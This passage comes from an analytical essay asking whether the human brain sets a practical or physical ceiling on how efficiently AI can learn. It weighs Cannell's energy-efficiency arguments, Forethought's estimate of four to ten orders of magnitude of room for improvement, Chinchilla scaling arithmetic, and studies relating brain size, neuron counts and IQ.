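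Another participant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (5×10^-17 joules) per bit per millimetre, roughly 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules Cannell had given as a lower bound. Cannell replied that he had meant a trade-off, in which signals like these save energy by taking up much more space. He also finds it telling that nerve fibres and the copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit, though the two developed independently.

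Byrnes gives a different explanation for the energy that chips use in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Today's transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a clear signal at less than one millivolt, but chips use the higher voltage for both. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes describes several devices that could let wires run at a lower voltage than transistors without breaking any law of physics, though he isn't confident that anyone will manage to mass-produce them.

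Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk presenting Cannell's ideas, but he had become much more sceptical by the end of the contest. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he judged that Cannell's model of energy loss in wires was probably invalid.

The brain may still be a very good design for a 10-watt machine made of cells. But even if all of Cannell's claims about the brain's energy efficiency were right, they wouldn't establish a ceiling on learning in any of the three senses, because all three concern how much a system can learn from a fixed number of operations.

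### AI can buy more power

A brain's energy supply is limited by what a person eats, but an AI developer can buy more electricity. In the prize discussion, Byrnes argued that an AI could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage. If a brain uses 20 watts, the AI would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

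Cannell largely agreed, but gave two reasons why energy still matters. A robot has to carry its power supply, so wasteful computing is a serious handicap for it. Total supply is also limited, since he put world power production at under 5 terawatts, which would run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, even if people used electricity for nothing else. These are good reasons to expect limits on how many AIs can run and where they can work, but not on how capable each one can be.

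Cheap power also weakens the argument about slack. Cannell assumes that AI reaches human level only when its hardware is nearly as efficient as the brain, but developers can get there sooner by using more electricity. He himself expects early brain-sized AIs to use up to 1 kilowatt each and later ones to use about 10 watts, about the same as a brain. Energy use would then fall by as much as a factor of 100 after AI had reached human level.

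### From efficient hardware to an efficient algorithm

*Brain Efficiency* leaves out software, which Cannell defines narrowly as the methods people learn and pass on, such as the reasoning a physicist uses to find a new theory. It partly covers the brain's learning algorithm under the headings of circuits and data, but gives much less evidence there than it does for energy. Cannell makes a fuller case for the algorithm in other essays.

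In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Cannell argues that genes supply only a starting point and that people learn nearly all their mental abilities from experience, by one general method. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the features of a visual area and could process visual input, though not quite as well as a normal visual area. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

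*A Decade Later* (2025), a post on the Vast.ai blog, treats the success of deep learning since then as confirmation of Cannell's idea. That success is good evidence that general learning methods can produce a wide range of abilities, but a very general method can still be slow. The ferret experiment shows that brain tissue can learn to see from an unusual starting point. It doesn't show whether a better algorithm could have learned the same from a tenth of the experience.

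Cannell also believes that the brain's way of learning is at least as good as backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how each connection should change. In 2015 he wrote that there was little agreement on how the brain does something equivalent. He has since said that the brain appears to use something similar to backpropagation but more effective.

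Neuroscientists have shown that the brain might learn as well as backpropagation does. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic as a description of the brain, and many scientists still think so. But the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* points to several long-standing proposals for how neurons could implement it. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, an article from a European neuroscience network, describes a newer theory in which cortical neurons learn patterns such as speech and music from locally available signals. If one of these theories is correct, the brain may match backpropagation, but none of them shows that the brain does better or that backpropagation is close to the best possible method.

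Cannell's main reason for extending his argument from the brain's hardware to its software is that the same evolutionary process shaped both over the same period. If the brain's cells are close to optimal, he argues, its learning algorithm probably is too. He also points to his early prediction that simple neural networks would become powerful once developers made them much larger. Cannell accepts that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

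A critic in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post seems right that Cannell has no complete argument about software for general reasoning, only evidence about vision and today's deep learning. A commenter on the contest results notes that a person may need several minutes to multiply two long decimals, despite the brain's efficient hardware. That is less than 0.01 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic from a brain that runs at perhaps 10^15 FLOP/s.

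Cannell doesn't treat the brain as an absolute ceiling. He says he has found possible improvements of perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but thinks AI will need much of that just to become powerful and general. He argues mainly against a sudden jump. His main difference with Forethought is over how much improvement will remain once AI reaches human level. He expects developers to have used up most of it by then, while Forethought expects at least four more orders of magnitude.

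### What evolution had reason to improve

By Cannell's figures, brain tissue uses about ten times as much power as the same amount of other tissue, and the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. An animal that could learn just as well with half the synapses would need less food, so selection should favour more efficient learning methods whenever they appear. Wolpert similarly told Open Philanthropy that the brain's huge energy use is grounds to presume that evolution has made it highly efficient.

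Cannell adds that evolution has found similar solutions several times. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains with billions of neurons in the cortex, along with lifespans of 40 years or more. AI researchers also arrived at neural networks. Cannell thinks this makes it unlikely that a radically better method exists.

Yudkowsky doubts that evolution has had enough time to bring the brain near the limit. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and nearly all life depends on it. General intelligence is far more recent. Cannell answers that animals have had neural networks for half a billion years and that a human brain is mostly a larger primate brain with a longer childhood. His answer is good for the basic learning algorithm, which is probably much older than our species, but weaker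 for abilities such as advanced mathematics, which evolution never had a chance to select for. Cannell himself says there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

Evolution favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, so even with unlimited time it would not have selected for the algorithm that learns most from each operation. An animal that learns slightly less may leave more offspring if it matures a year earlier or needs less food. Many of the limits on a brain, such as its slow signals and the size of the skull, don't apply to a computer, so the best algorithm for a brain may be a poor choice for a computer.

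Evolution can also get stuck, because it works by small changes, and a change that makes an animal worse off usually disappears even if it is the first step towards something much better. For example, the nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down into the chest and back up the neck, a detour of several metres. The route made sense in its fishlike ancestors, and no series of small improvements has replaced it. A new learning rule could be even harder for evolution to reach if it needed changes to synapses, wiring and rewards all at once, whereas an engineer can delete the old algorithm and try another.

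This also makes the repeated discoveries less impressive. Primates, whales and elephants inherited the same kind of cortex from a common mammalian ancestor. They show that a larger version of this cortex can be useful, but not that evolution found the same learning algorithm three separate times. AI researchers took the idea of neural networks partly from the brain, so their success isn't an independent discovery either.

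The evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect that small changes to the brain's algorithm, using the same cells and food, wouldn't help much, but it supports a ceiling only on algorithms that share the brain's restrictions.

### Running out of better algorithms

Some sceptics expect AI algorithms to stop improving for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Their arguments are mostly about a practical ceiling set by which algorithms researchers can find.

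Cannell draws one such argument from video games. Each new generation of hardware let programmers do things that had been impossible, and the best of them learned to use nearly all of its power within a few years. Even the best programmer is unlikely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern game engine, running on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977. If software usually catches up with hardware this quickly, there may be few huge improvements left to find for today's chips. Cannell adds that each year of smooth progress makes it less likely that a vastly better design remains undiscovered.

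The comparison is weaker than it looks, because game programmers knew exactly what they wanted to put on the screen and understood most of the techniques for doing it. Nobody knows what the best learning algorithm would look like, so it is much harder to tell whether researchers are close to finding it.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI algorithms to methods for sorting a list. The largest gains came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959. Later methods, such as Timsort in 2002, brought much smaller gains.

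Sorting is a useful example because we can calculate how much room for improvement was left. To sort a million items in random order, a simple version of BubbleSort makes about 500 billion comparisons. QuickSort, invented in 1959, makes about 25 million on average, a 20,000-fold improvement. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can average fewer than about 18.5 million, so no later method of this kind could cut QuickSort's average by more than about a quarter.

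That proof establishes a ceiling of the physical kind, since it covers every possible program that sorts by comparing items. Nobody has proved anything like it for learning at the brain's level. Without such a proof, we can't tell whether the brain is close to the limit, like QuickSort, or far from it, like BubbleSort. The example also shows that better software alone can sometimes improve efficiency by more than four orders of magnitude, and that the gain can grow with the size of the problem.

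The essay also forecasts that AI will run short of data and struggle with a world that is hard to predict. It puts the likely upper limit at the level of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows, which would still be well beyond any real person.

When a reader objected that AI uses data far less efficiently than people do, the author agreed that the essay's argument about algorithms was its weakest. The author is surprised that researchers haven't found any huge improvements after 40 years of work on some of today's networks, but is also puzzled that a brain can do so much on 12 watts while AI companies need server farms.

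## The case that the brain's learning could be much improved

In a Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden make the most detailed argument against a ceiling. They estimate that better software could make learning four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in the brain. To get this figure, they list seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person, estimate a range for each, and multiply the ranges together.

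| Gain over the brain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best human variants | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
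| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven | 7,290 to 9×10^13 | 3.9 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden then lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10, partly because 14 seemed extremely high and partly because they might have counted some gains twice.

### Too many synapses for one lifetime

The widest range in the list comes from a finding about language models. A bigger network learns more from each data point but needs more computation to process it, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to balance size against data. In 2022 DeepMind found that the best balance for models like Chinchilla was about 20 data points per parameter. Forethought counts 10^14 synapses in the brain but only 10^9 data points. If a synapse counts as a parameter, that is two million times less data than DeepMind's ratio would require.

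Forethought calculates that a balanced network could match the brain's performance with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. DeepMind's formula shows where a figure like this comes from. For a network with N parameters and D data points, the error above the minimum that no network can avoid is

406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With the brain's numbers, the first term is 0.007 and the second is 1.24, so nearly all the error comes from a shortage of data. A balanced network with 330 million parameters and 6.6 billion data points has the same total error. Training it takes about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per data point, or about 1/77,000 of the brain's 10^24.

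This saving is downward, while Forethought's range covers upward gains, but the formula gives a similar answer for those. A balanced network that used the full 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion data points. A learner that kept the brain's 100,000 synapses per data point would need about 10^29 FLOP to perform as well, so the gain is five orders of magnitude. But collecting that much data at one data point per second would take about 58,000 years.

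The result depends heavily on how we count a person's experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, and that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions.

| What counts as experience | Data points | FLOP for a balanced network with the same error | Saving on 10^24 FLOP |
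|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2×10^8 | 7×10^17 | 1.4 million times |
| One data point per second | 10^9 | 1.3×10^19 | 77,000 times |
| Ten data points per second | 10^10 | 9×10^20 | 1,100 times |
| All the senses | 10^11 | 6×10^22 | 17 times |

Forethought's range of 10 to 100,000 is therefore a fair picture of the uncertainty about data alone, even if the formula applies to brains.

### Whether the formula applies to brains

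Taken literally, the formula implies that a network with 330 million parameters and 6.6 billion data points would perform about as well as a human brain. One version of GPT-2 was about that size, and it could barely keep a story consistent for a page. DeepMind fitted the formula to one type of network trained on internet text, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a brain. A weaker form of the argument might still work. If the brain follows a law of the same shape but starts from a much better position, more data could help it by a similar factor. Forethought accepts that the best balance between parameters and data could be completely different for a brain.

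Patel argues that the brain's size can't explain why people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than AI models do. Larger networks need less data, and the brain has 10^14 synapses, but by DeepMind's formula even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data than a balanced one to reach the same error. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. If so, the figure of 4.5 orders of magnitude has little basis. The true gain would be smaller if the brain already extracts most of what it can from its experience, or larger if its algorithm would make unusually good use of more experience.

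The spare synapses may even be useful. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, proposes that a huge network trained aggressively on a small, varied dataset finds general solutions, while a smaller one trained on trillions of words relies more on memorising. If so, a brain with fewer synapses and more data would know more facts but handle new problems less well. The essay calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

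Some evidence suggests that the brain has synapses to spare. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and reason. The brain is short of data because no animal lives for thousands of years, and each extra year of childhood is another year in which it might die before reproducing. DeepMind's balance between model size and data minimises computation, but there was no evolutionary pressure to do that. A brain-like learner would very probably benefit from much more experience than one life provides, but no one knows by how much.

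To get this gain, AI developers would need an algorithm that learns as well as a brain from a little data and keeps improving when given a lot. Just adding data to today's models wouldn't be enough. Patel notes that leading models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or parts of words, up to about a million times as many as a person encounters. They still seem to learn less from each operation than people do.

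Byrnes considers a more general version of this problem in *Foom & Doom 1*. Advantages such as copying and speed might help AI reach human level by making up for other weaknesses, which would leave less to gain afterwards. Byrnes replies that progress can stall near human level only if something specific holds it back, and sees no likely candidate for brain-like AI. But the objection already applies to language models, which have used their advantage in data to make up for other weaknesses.

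### More relevant and better data

A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things that matter for AI research, while a machine could spend all 24. Forethought's lower figure of three comes from this ratio. Its upper figure of ten also allows for the time the expert spent learning poetry, history and other things.

But it is hard to tell which experience is irrelevant. A toddler stacking blocks learns about objects, space and cause, and an engineer relies on all three. When Davidson defended a similar estimate online, one reader objected that people spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of that learning. Davidson asked whether the reader would accept that large gains were possible from the age of five or six. The reader agreed that learning at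 ten is probably far from optimal.

If learning in the first five years can't be improved, then the computation needed for a thirty-year education can be cut at most sixfold, even if everything after the age of five takes none. This doesn't limit how much an AI could learn from the full thirty years' worth of computation, because a developer could still use the other 25 years' worth on much better lessons.

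The range for better data is 3 to 300. An excellent teacher or textbook can already explain in an hour what a student might take days to work out from poor notes. Forethought expects AI to choose and write even better material, including demonstrations of skills at a level no person has reached.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the upper end. So far, developers have improved data by filtering out bad text and paying skilled people to show how they work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. These methods rely on abilities people already have. To get examples better than the best human work, an AI has to create them, perhaps by thinking about each problem for a long time, which takes computation. Forethought still expects this to work, because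 setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

How much a learner can get from a fixed amount of computation depends partly on how much of it goes into producing the data. Suppose better data lets a model learn from 10^24 FLOP what would otherwise take 3×10^26. That looks like a 300-fold gain, but if producing the data took 10^26 FLOP, the real gain is about threefold. A developer who trained a thousand models on the same data could spread that computation across them and keep most of the 300-fold gain.

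### Slow signals, separate synapses and local learning

Forethought also gives three examples of things a brain can't do because of what it is made of. It guesses that removing these constraints would improve learning by a factor of 3 to 100.

One constraint is the speed of signals. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, which is about a million times slower than signals on a chip, and many fibres are far slower. A brain therefore has to keep regions that work together close to each other, and it can't use a method that needs thousands of steps to recognise a face. This rules out many algorithms that might learn more from the same number of operations, even though slow wiring doesn't make any single operation less useful.

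The brain also can't share connection strengths between different places. An artificial network can learn one edge detector with 25 numbers and apply it at 10,000 points in an image, so each image gives it 10,000 chances to improve the same 25 numbers. A brain needs separate synapses for each point, 250,000 in all, and each set learns only from whatever appears there. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use the same connection strengths at every position in a text. People partly compensate by moving their eyes, which brings everything they look at to the same small patch of the retina.

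The last constraint is that a synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, billions of synapses have contributed to the stroke, but none of them directly receives information about how much it contributed to the mistake. Backpropagation calculates this contribution for every connection in an artificial network.

How much local learning limits the brain depends on how the brain learns, which nobody knows. If the cortex does something similar to backpropagation by other means, the gain from escaping local learning could be small. Byrnes notes in *Response to Blake Richards* that Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, has worked on theories of this kind. The experimental evidence favours Forethought's view. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, every biologically plausible learning rule proposed so far does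 worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. These rules may be poor guesses about what the brain does, however. The essay also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

Calculating weight changes by backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, which is why training takes six FLOP per parameter per data point and running takes only two. If a brain can adjust its synapses with almost no extra computation as it runs, a network trained by backpropagation has to learn three times as much from each example to match the brain's learning per FLOP.

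Forethought points out that AI hardware also brings new constraints. A synapse stores its connection strength where the brain uses it, while a chip has to fetch each number from memory, so algorithms with sparse signals like the brain's run slowly even if they need fewer operations. Evolution could also adapt the brain's cells and algorithm to each other over millions of years, whereas developers can adapt only the software if chips are held fixed. Some algorithms that would learn more per operation might therefore be too slow to use, and the range of 3 to 100 doesn't clearly include a reduction for that.

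### Better genes and better learning rules

People with similar brains differ greatly in ability. Forethought suggests that combining all the best gene variants, and then making more changes of the same kind, might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. About two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average, so no one has ever been that far above it.

Forethought converts IQ points into computation using a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning adds about 30 points. At that rate, a 100-point improvement is worth 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. If a doubling added only 15 points, the same improvement would be worth a factor of 100. Some of the variation between people also comes from brain size, and a bigger brain uses more computation.

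The next item is better learning rules. Evolution was limited in the rules it could produce, because the genome can hold at most about 10^9 bits of instructions for learning. AI could write a much longer algorithm. In the extreme case, programmers could put knowledge in directly, so the machine wouldn't have to learn it.

Built-in knowledge has to come from somewhere, though. A calculator doesn't have to learn multiplication because engineers already understood it and built it in. An AI that starts with a built-in physics textbook needs less computation to learn physics, but it has also received data that the person didn't get. And a longer algorithm isn't necessarily better, since the code that trains a powerful language model can be quite short.

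Forethought's factor of 3 to 30 for better learning rules is the least well supported number in the list. When a reader asked Davidson why it wasn't 300, or three million, given that the known laws of physics hardly restrict it, he agreed that it was the weakest part of the estimate. He had included it to cover unlisted improvements, after a reviewer pointed out that there might be some. For items like this, he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess. He also said he had probably understated the uncertainty.

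The same criticism applies to the lower end. Someone who thinks evolution found nearly the best possible learning rule would put the factor at 1, and nothing in Forethought's paper would prove them wrong. Every item on the list starts at a factor of three or more, so the low total of four orders of magnitude assumes that all seven gains are real.

### How much remains with the same experience

Forethought doesn't split its total into data and algorithms, but the split matters a great deal for whether the brain is a ceiling.

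| Type of gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Data (first three items) | 90 to 300 million | 2 to 8.5 |
| Learning algorithm (next three items) | 27 to 30,000 | 1.4 to 4.5 |
| Coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

Most of the upper range comes from data. All three items about data apply if the machine has the brain's computation and can use any data, but most no longer apply if it has to learn from only one person's experience. In that case, the learner might recover some of the benefit by using a smaller network and going over the same experience many times, as the best BabyLM entries did with their text.

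Better coordination could make a team of AIs much more capable than a team of people, but it also doesn't affect how much one learner can learn from a given amount of computation. Forethought argues that people have to share ideas through language, which is slow and loses detail, while copies of an AI could pass their internal activity straight to each other. Speech carries only about 40 bits per second. At that rate, it would take more than an hour to say a list of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each, which one AI could send another in an instant.

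That leaves 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude for better algorithms with the same computation and experience. If the cut from 14 to 10 applies evenly to every item, the upper end falls to about 3.2. This is much less than the headline range of four to ten orders of magnitude. It is surprisingly close to the view of Cannell, who argues that the brain is near the limit but has suggested that improvements of perhaps a few orders of magnitude are possible.

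Even the low estimate, a factor of 27, would be a gain of about 140 IQ points by Forethought's conversion, if the IQ scale is meaningful that far beyond the human range. So the low estimate still contradicts a ceiling at human level, if the three algorithm gains are real.

### How far to trust the total

Multiplying the factors assumes that making one gain leaves the others fully available, but some clearly overlap. Replacing local learning with something like backpropagation would itself improve the learning rule, so that gain could be counted under either heading. Exceptionally able people may also have a better learning rule, or they may simply be interested in ideas and so spend more hours on relevant material. But gains can also reinforce each other, since a learning rule that handles large amounts of data well is more useful to a machine that has them.

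Adding up all the highest guesses also exaggerates the range, because it is unlikely that every item is at its maximum. If the items are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, the total has about a 90% chance of being between 6.5 and 11.3 orders of magnitude. The algorithm items alone would probably add up to between two and four. About two thirds of the variance in the total comes from the first item, the brain's shortage of data, so a good measurement of how brain-like learners improve with more experience would narrow the estimate of the total more than refining all the other guesses would.

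This calculation assumes Forethought's ranges are right, but they may all be wrong in the same direction. One reader called 13 orders of magnitude of software progress (five to catch up with the brain and eight beyond it) implausible. Davidson agreed that it sounded like a lot, but answered that the list of possible gains easily came to more than eight, and that the estimate was about ultimate limits. His reply isn't very convincing, because the sizes of those gains are what is in doubt.

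Another reader thought that 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain wasn't so extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors began far behind anything evolution had produced, while the estimate starts from the brain, which evolution had already improved for hundreds of millions of years. That is a good reason to expect less room for improvement over the brain than there was over the first transistors, but we can't work out from it how much less.

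Past AI progress isn't a good test either. Forethought notes that the largest efficiency gain Epoch AI has found was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. But that was a downward gain, and Forethought's estimate covers only upward gains. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson accepted that it weakened the argument for a low limit.

The other half of the sum, the distance from AI to the brain, has changed since Forethought first estimated it. In Forethought's March 2025 note on physical limits, GPT-6 was a hypothetical model trained with 10^29 FLOP. That would put it five orders of magnitude behind the brain if each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's. Adding the estimated four to ten orders of magnitude between the brain and the limit gave a midpoint of about 12. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in fact used nearly 10^27 FLOP, which would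 reduce the gap between AI and the brain to three orders of magnitude and the midpoint to ten. This change is not evidence about the distance from the brain to the limit.

### Other ways to exceed a brain

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* gives a shorter list of ways to improve on the brain. It doesn't quantify them, and only some match items in Forethought's list.

| Improvement | Does it need more hardware? | Closest item in Forethought's list |
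|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Yes | None |
| Higher speed | Yes, though the total computation for a task can stay the same | None |
| Better motivation | No | More relevant data |
| More of whatever sets geniuses apart | Only where the cause is a bigger brain | Combining the best human variants |
| Copies that merge what they learn | Yes, for every copy that runs at the same time | Coordination |

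The first entry in Byrnes's list, more neurons, conflicts with the largest item in Forethought's. If the brain follows DeepMind's formula, it already has far too many synapses for its data, and doubling them would reduce its error by only about 0.1%. If more neurons would help a lot, as Byrnes expects, then the formula describes brains poorly, and the 4.5 orders of magnitude that Forethought derives from it are doubtful. The two lists can't both be right on this point, so it would be a mistake to add their gains together.

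Byrnes also compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of research, but making it far better than any human took very little more. In Go, human level was far from the limit. However, AlphaZero surpassed people through more training, which took more computation and more games than any person could play. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AI can go well past people, but not that it can do so with only the computation and experience a human brain has.

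Developers can copy a trained AI, which saves computation when they need a group of experts rather than just one. Brains can't be copied, so training a thousand human experts takes a thousand lifetimes of learning, or 10^27 FLOP. A developer could train one AI with 10^24 FLOP and copy it a thousand times, using a thousandth of the computation to train the group even if the AI learns no better than a person. Each copy still needs its own hardware to run, and all the copies start with the same knowledge. To get a thousand different specialists, the developer would have to train each copy further, and would save computation only on the learning that the specialists share.

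## What differences between people and species show

Two students can have brains of similar size and spend the same years in the same classrooms, yet one later proves new theorems while the other never gets comfortable with algebra. Their genomes differ at only about one letter in a thousand, and both learn with the same kind of cortex. If these small differences have large effects on what people can learn and discover, small changes to the brain's learning algorithm may greatly improve it. It would also be surprising if evolution had already found the best version.

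Forethought relies on this argument when it allows a factor of 3 to 10 for combining the best human variants. To judge that factor, we need to know how much computation corresponds to a given difference in ability. Researchers usually measure differences in ability in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely a group is spread around its average. One SD of IQ is 15 points, so an IQ of 145 is three SDs above the average.

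### From brain size to IQ

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research uses brain size to make one estimate of how much IQ rises with training computation. One standard deviation (SD) of brain volume is about 12%, and each extra SD of volume goes with about 0.3 SD of IQ. Twenty successive 12% increases would make a brain about ten times as large. If every step added 0.3 SD, the larger brain would score 6 SD higher, or 90 IQ points. Greenblatt first assumes that a brain's learning computation rises in proportion to its volume, which gives 6 SD per order of magnitude (OOM) of training computation.

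Several corrections bring the figure down to between 3 and 5. Larger brains may have more synapses per neuron, because each neuron has more neighbours to connect to. Chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than people. If the number of synapses rises with the square of volume, a brain ten times larger does 100 times as much computation, and the rate halves to 3 SD per OOM. Greenblatt also considers an intermediate case, in which 12% more volume brings 19% more synapses. He gets 5 SD per OOM, but a tenfold increase in synapses takes only about 13 steps of 19%, which gives 4.

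An AI developer with 100 times as much computation would normally train a network ten times as large on ten times as much data. If that network is the right comparison for a tenfold larger brain, the rate is again 3 SD per OOM. A tenfold larger brain also uses ten times as much computation whenever it thinks, whereas an AI trained with ten times the computation uses only about three times as much to run. For this reason, Greenblatt lowers the estimate to 4 or 5. However, a larger brain gets no extra experience, while a developer can increase both size and data, which is a reason for a higher estimate.

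All these versions extrapolate far beyond the data. A brain three standard deviations above average in volume is only about twice as large as one three standard deviations below. Nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold for a brain ten times the usual size.

### Whether larger brains cause higher IQ

A correlation of 0.3 doesn't show that extra brain tissue makes people more able. For example, well-fed children might grow larger brains and also go to better schools, and a healthy set of genes might improve the brain in several ways at once.

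The correlation between brain volume and IQ is probably a little lower than Greenblatt assumes. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 194 groups with more than 26,000 people in total. It found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people, so brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Other reasonable ways of choosing and analysing the studies gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Researchers had also been more likely to publish large correlations, so the true figure may be slightly below 0.24.

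Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation between brain size and test scores in children and teenagers as in adults. Ageing is therefore unlikely to explain much of the correlation, although Greenblatt worries that ageing inflates it, because ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores for other reasons.

Comparing siblings removes many other shared causes of brain size and intelligence, because siblings have the same parents and usually the same home. Early sibling studies, such as *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* by Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, found no link, but they had fewer than 100 participants. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) used brain scans of 1,022 people and found a correlation of 0.18 within families. In a second sample of 2,698 people, they found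 a correlation of 0.19 using head circumference.

Genetics provides another test. If brain size affects IQ, gene variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise IQ too, but variants that raise IQ don't have to enlarge the brain, because they can act in other ways. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. The 24 variants with the clearest effects on brain volume all shifted IQ in the same direction. Of 243 variants with clear effects on IQ, only 151 (62%) shifted brain volume in the same direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

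The first of these patterns weakened when larger studies added more variants, so brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. But the second pattern is informative about algorithms, because most of the genetic influence on IQ seems to work through something other than a bigger brain.

Each correlation implies a different exchange rate:

| Correlation between brain size and IQ | SD per OOM if computation rises in proportion to volume | SD per OOM if it rises with the square of volume |
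|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (lowest estimate from the combined studies) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.18 (siblings) | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.24 (best estimate from the combined studies) | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.37 (highest estimate from the combined studies) | 7.5 | 3.8 |

The sibling figure is the best evidence of cause and effect, and it suggests about 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude, somewhat below Greenblatt's corrected range.

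Even this rate holds only for brains of the same general build. Men's brains are roughly 10% larger than women's on average. At 0.3 SD for every 12%, that would predict a gap of about 4 IQ points. Yet the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that men and women differ very little, if at all, in average intelligence, and suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

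### A larger primate brain

Brain size varies much more between species than between people. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain" in its title. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as expected for a primate brain of its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

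These counts fit Cannell's view that a human brain is mostly a larger primate brain with a longer childhood. If he is right, evolution got from apes to people by scaling up an existing design, much as AI developers do. However, we can't tell from neuron counts whether the learning rule changed, because two brains with the same number of neurons could adjust their synapses in different ways.

The step from chimpanzees to people also gives a rough check on Greenblatt's calculation. People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which is about half an OOM more. At 6 SD per OOM, the predicted gap is about 3 SD, or 44 IQ points, which would put an average chimpanzee at 56 on the human scale. But people with an IQ of 56 usually learn to talk and hold conversations, and no chimpanzee has learned a human language. Either size matters much more between species than among people, or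 people have some other advantage, possibly a better algorithm, a longer childhood, or language itself, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones worked out.

The comparison is crude because species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against describing any species as uniformly more intelligent than another, since each has abilities suited to its own way of life.

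Elephants show that having more neurons isn't enough for human-level reasoning. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. The cortex, the region that matters most for reasoning, has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person.

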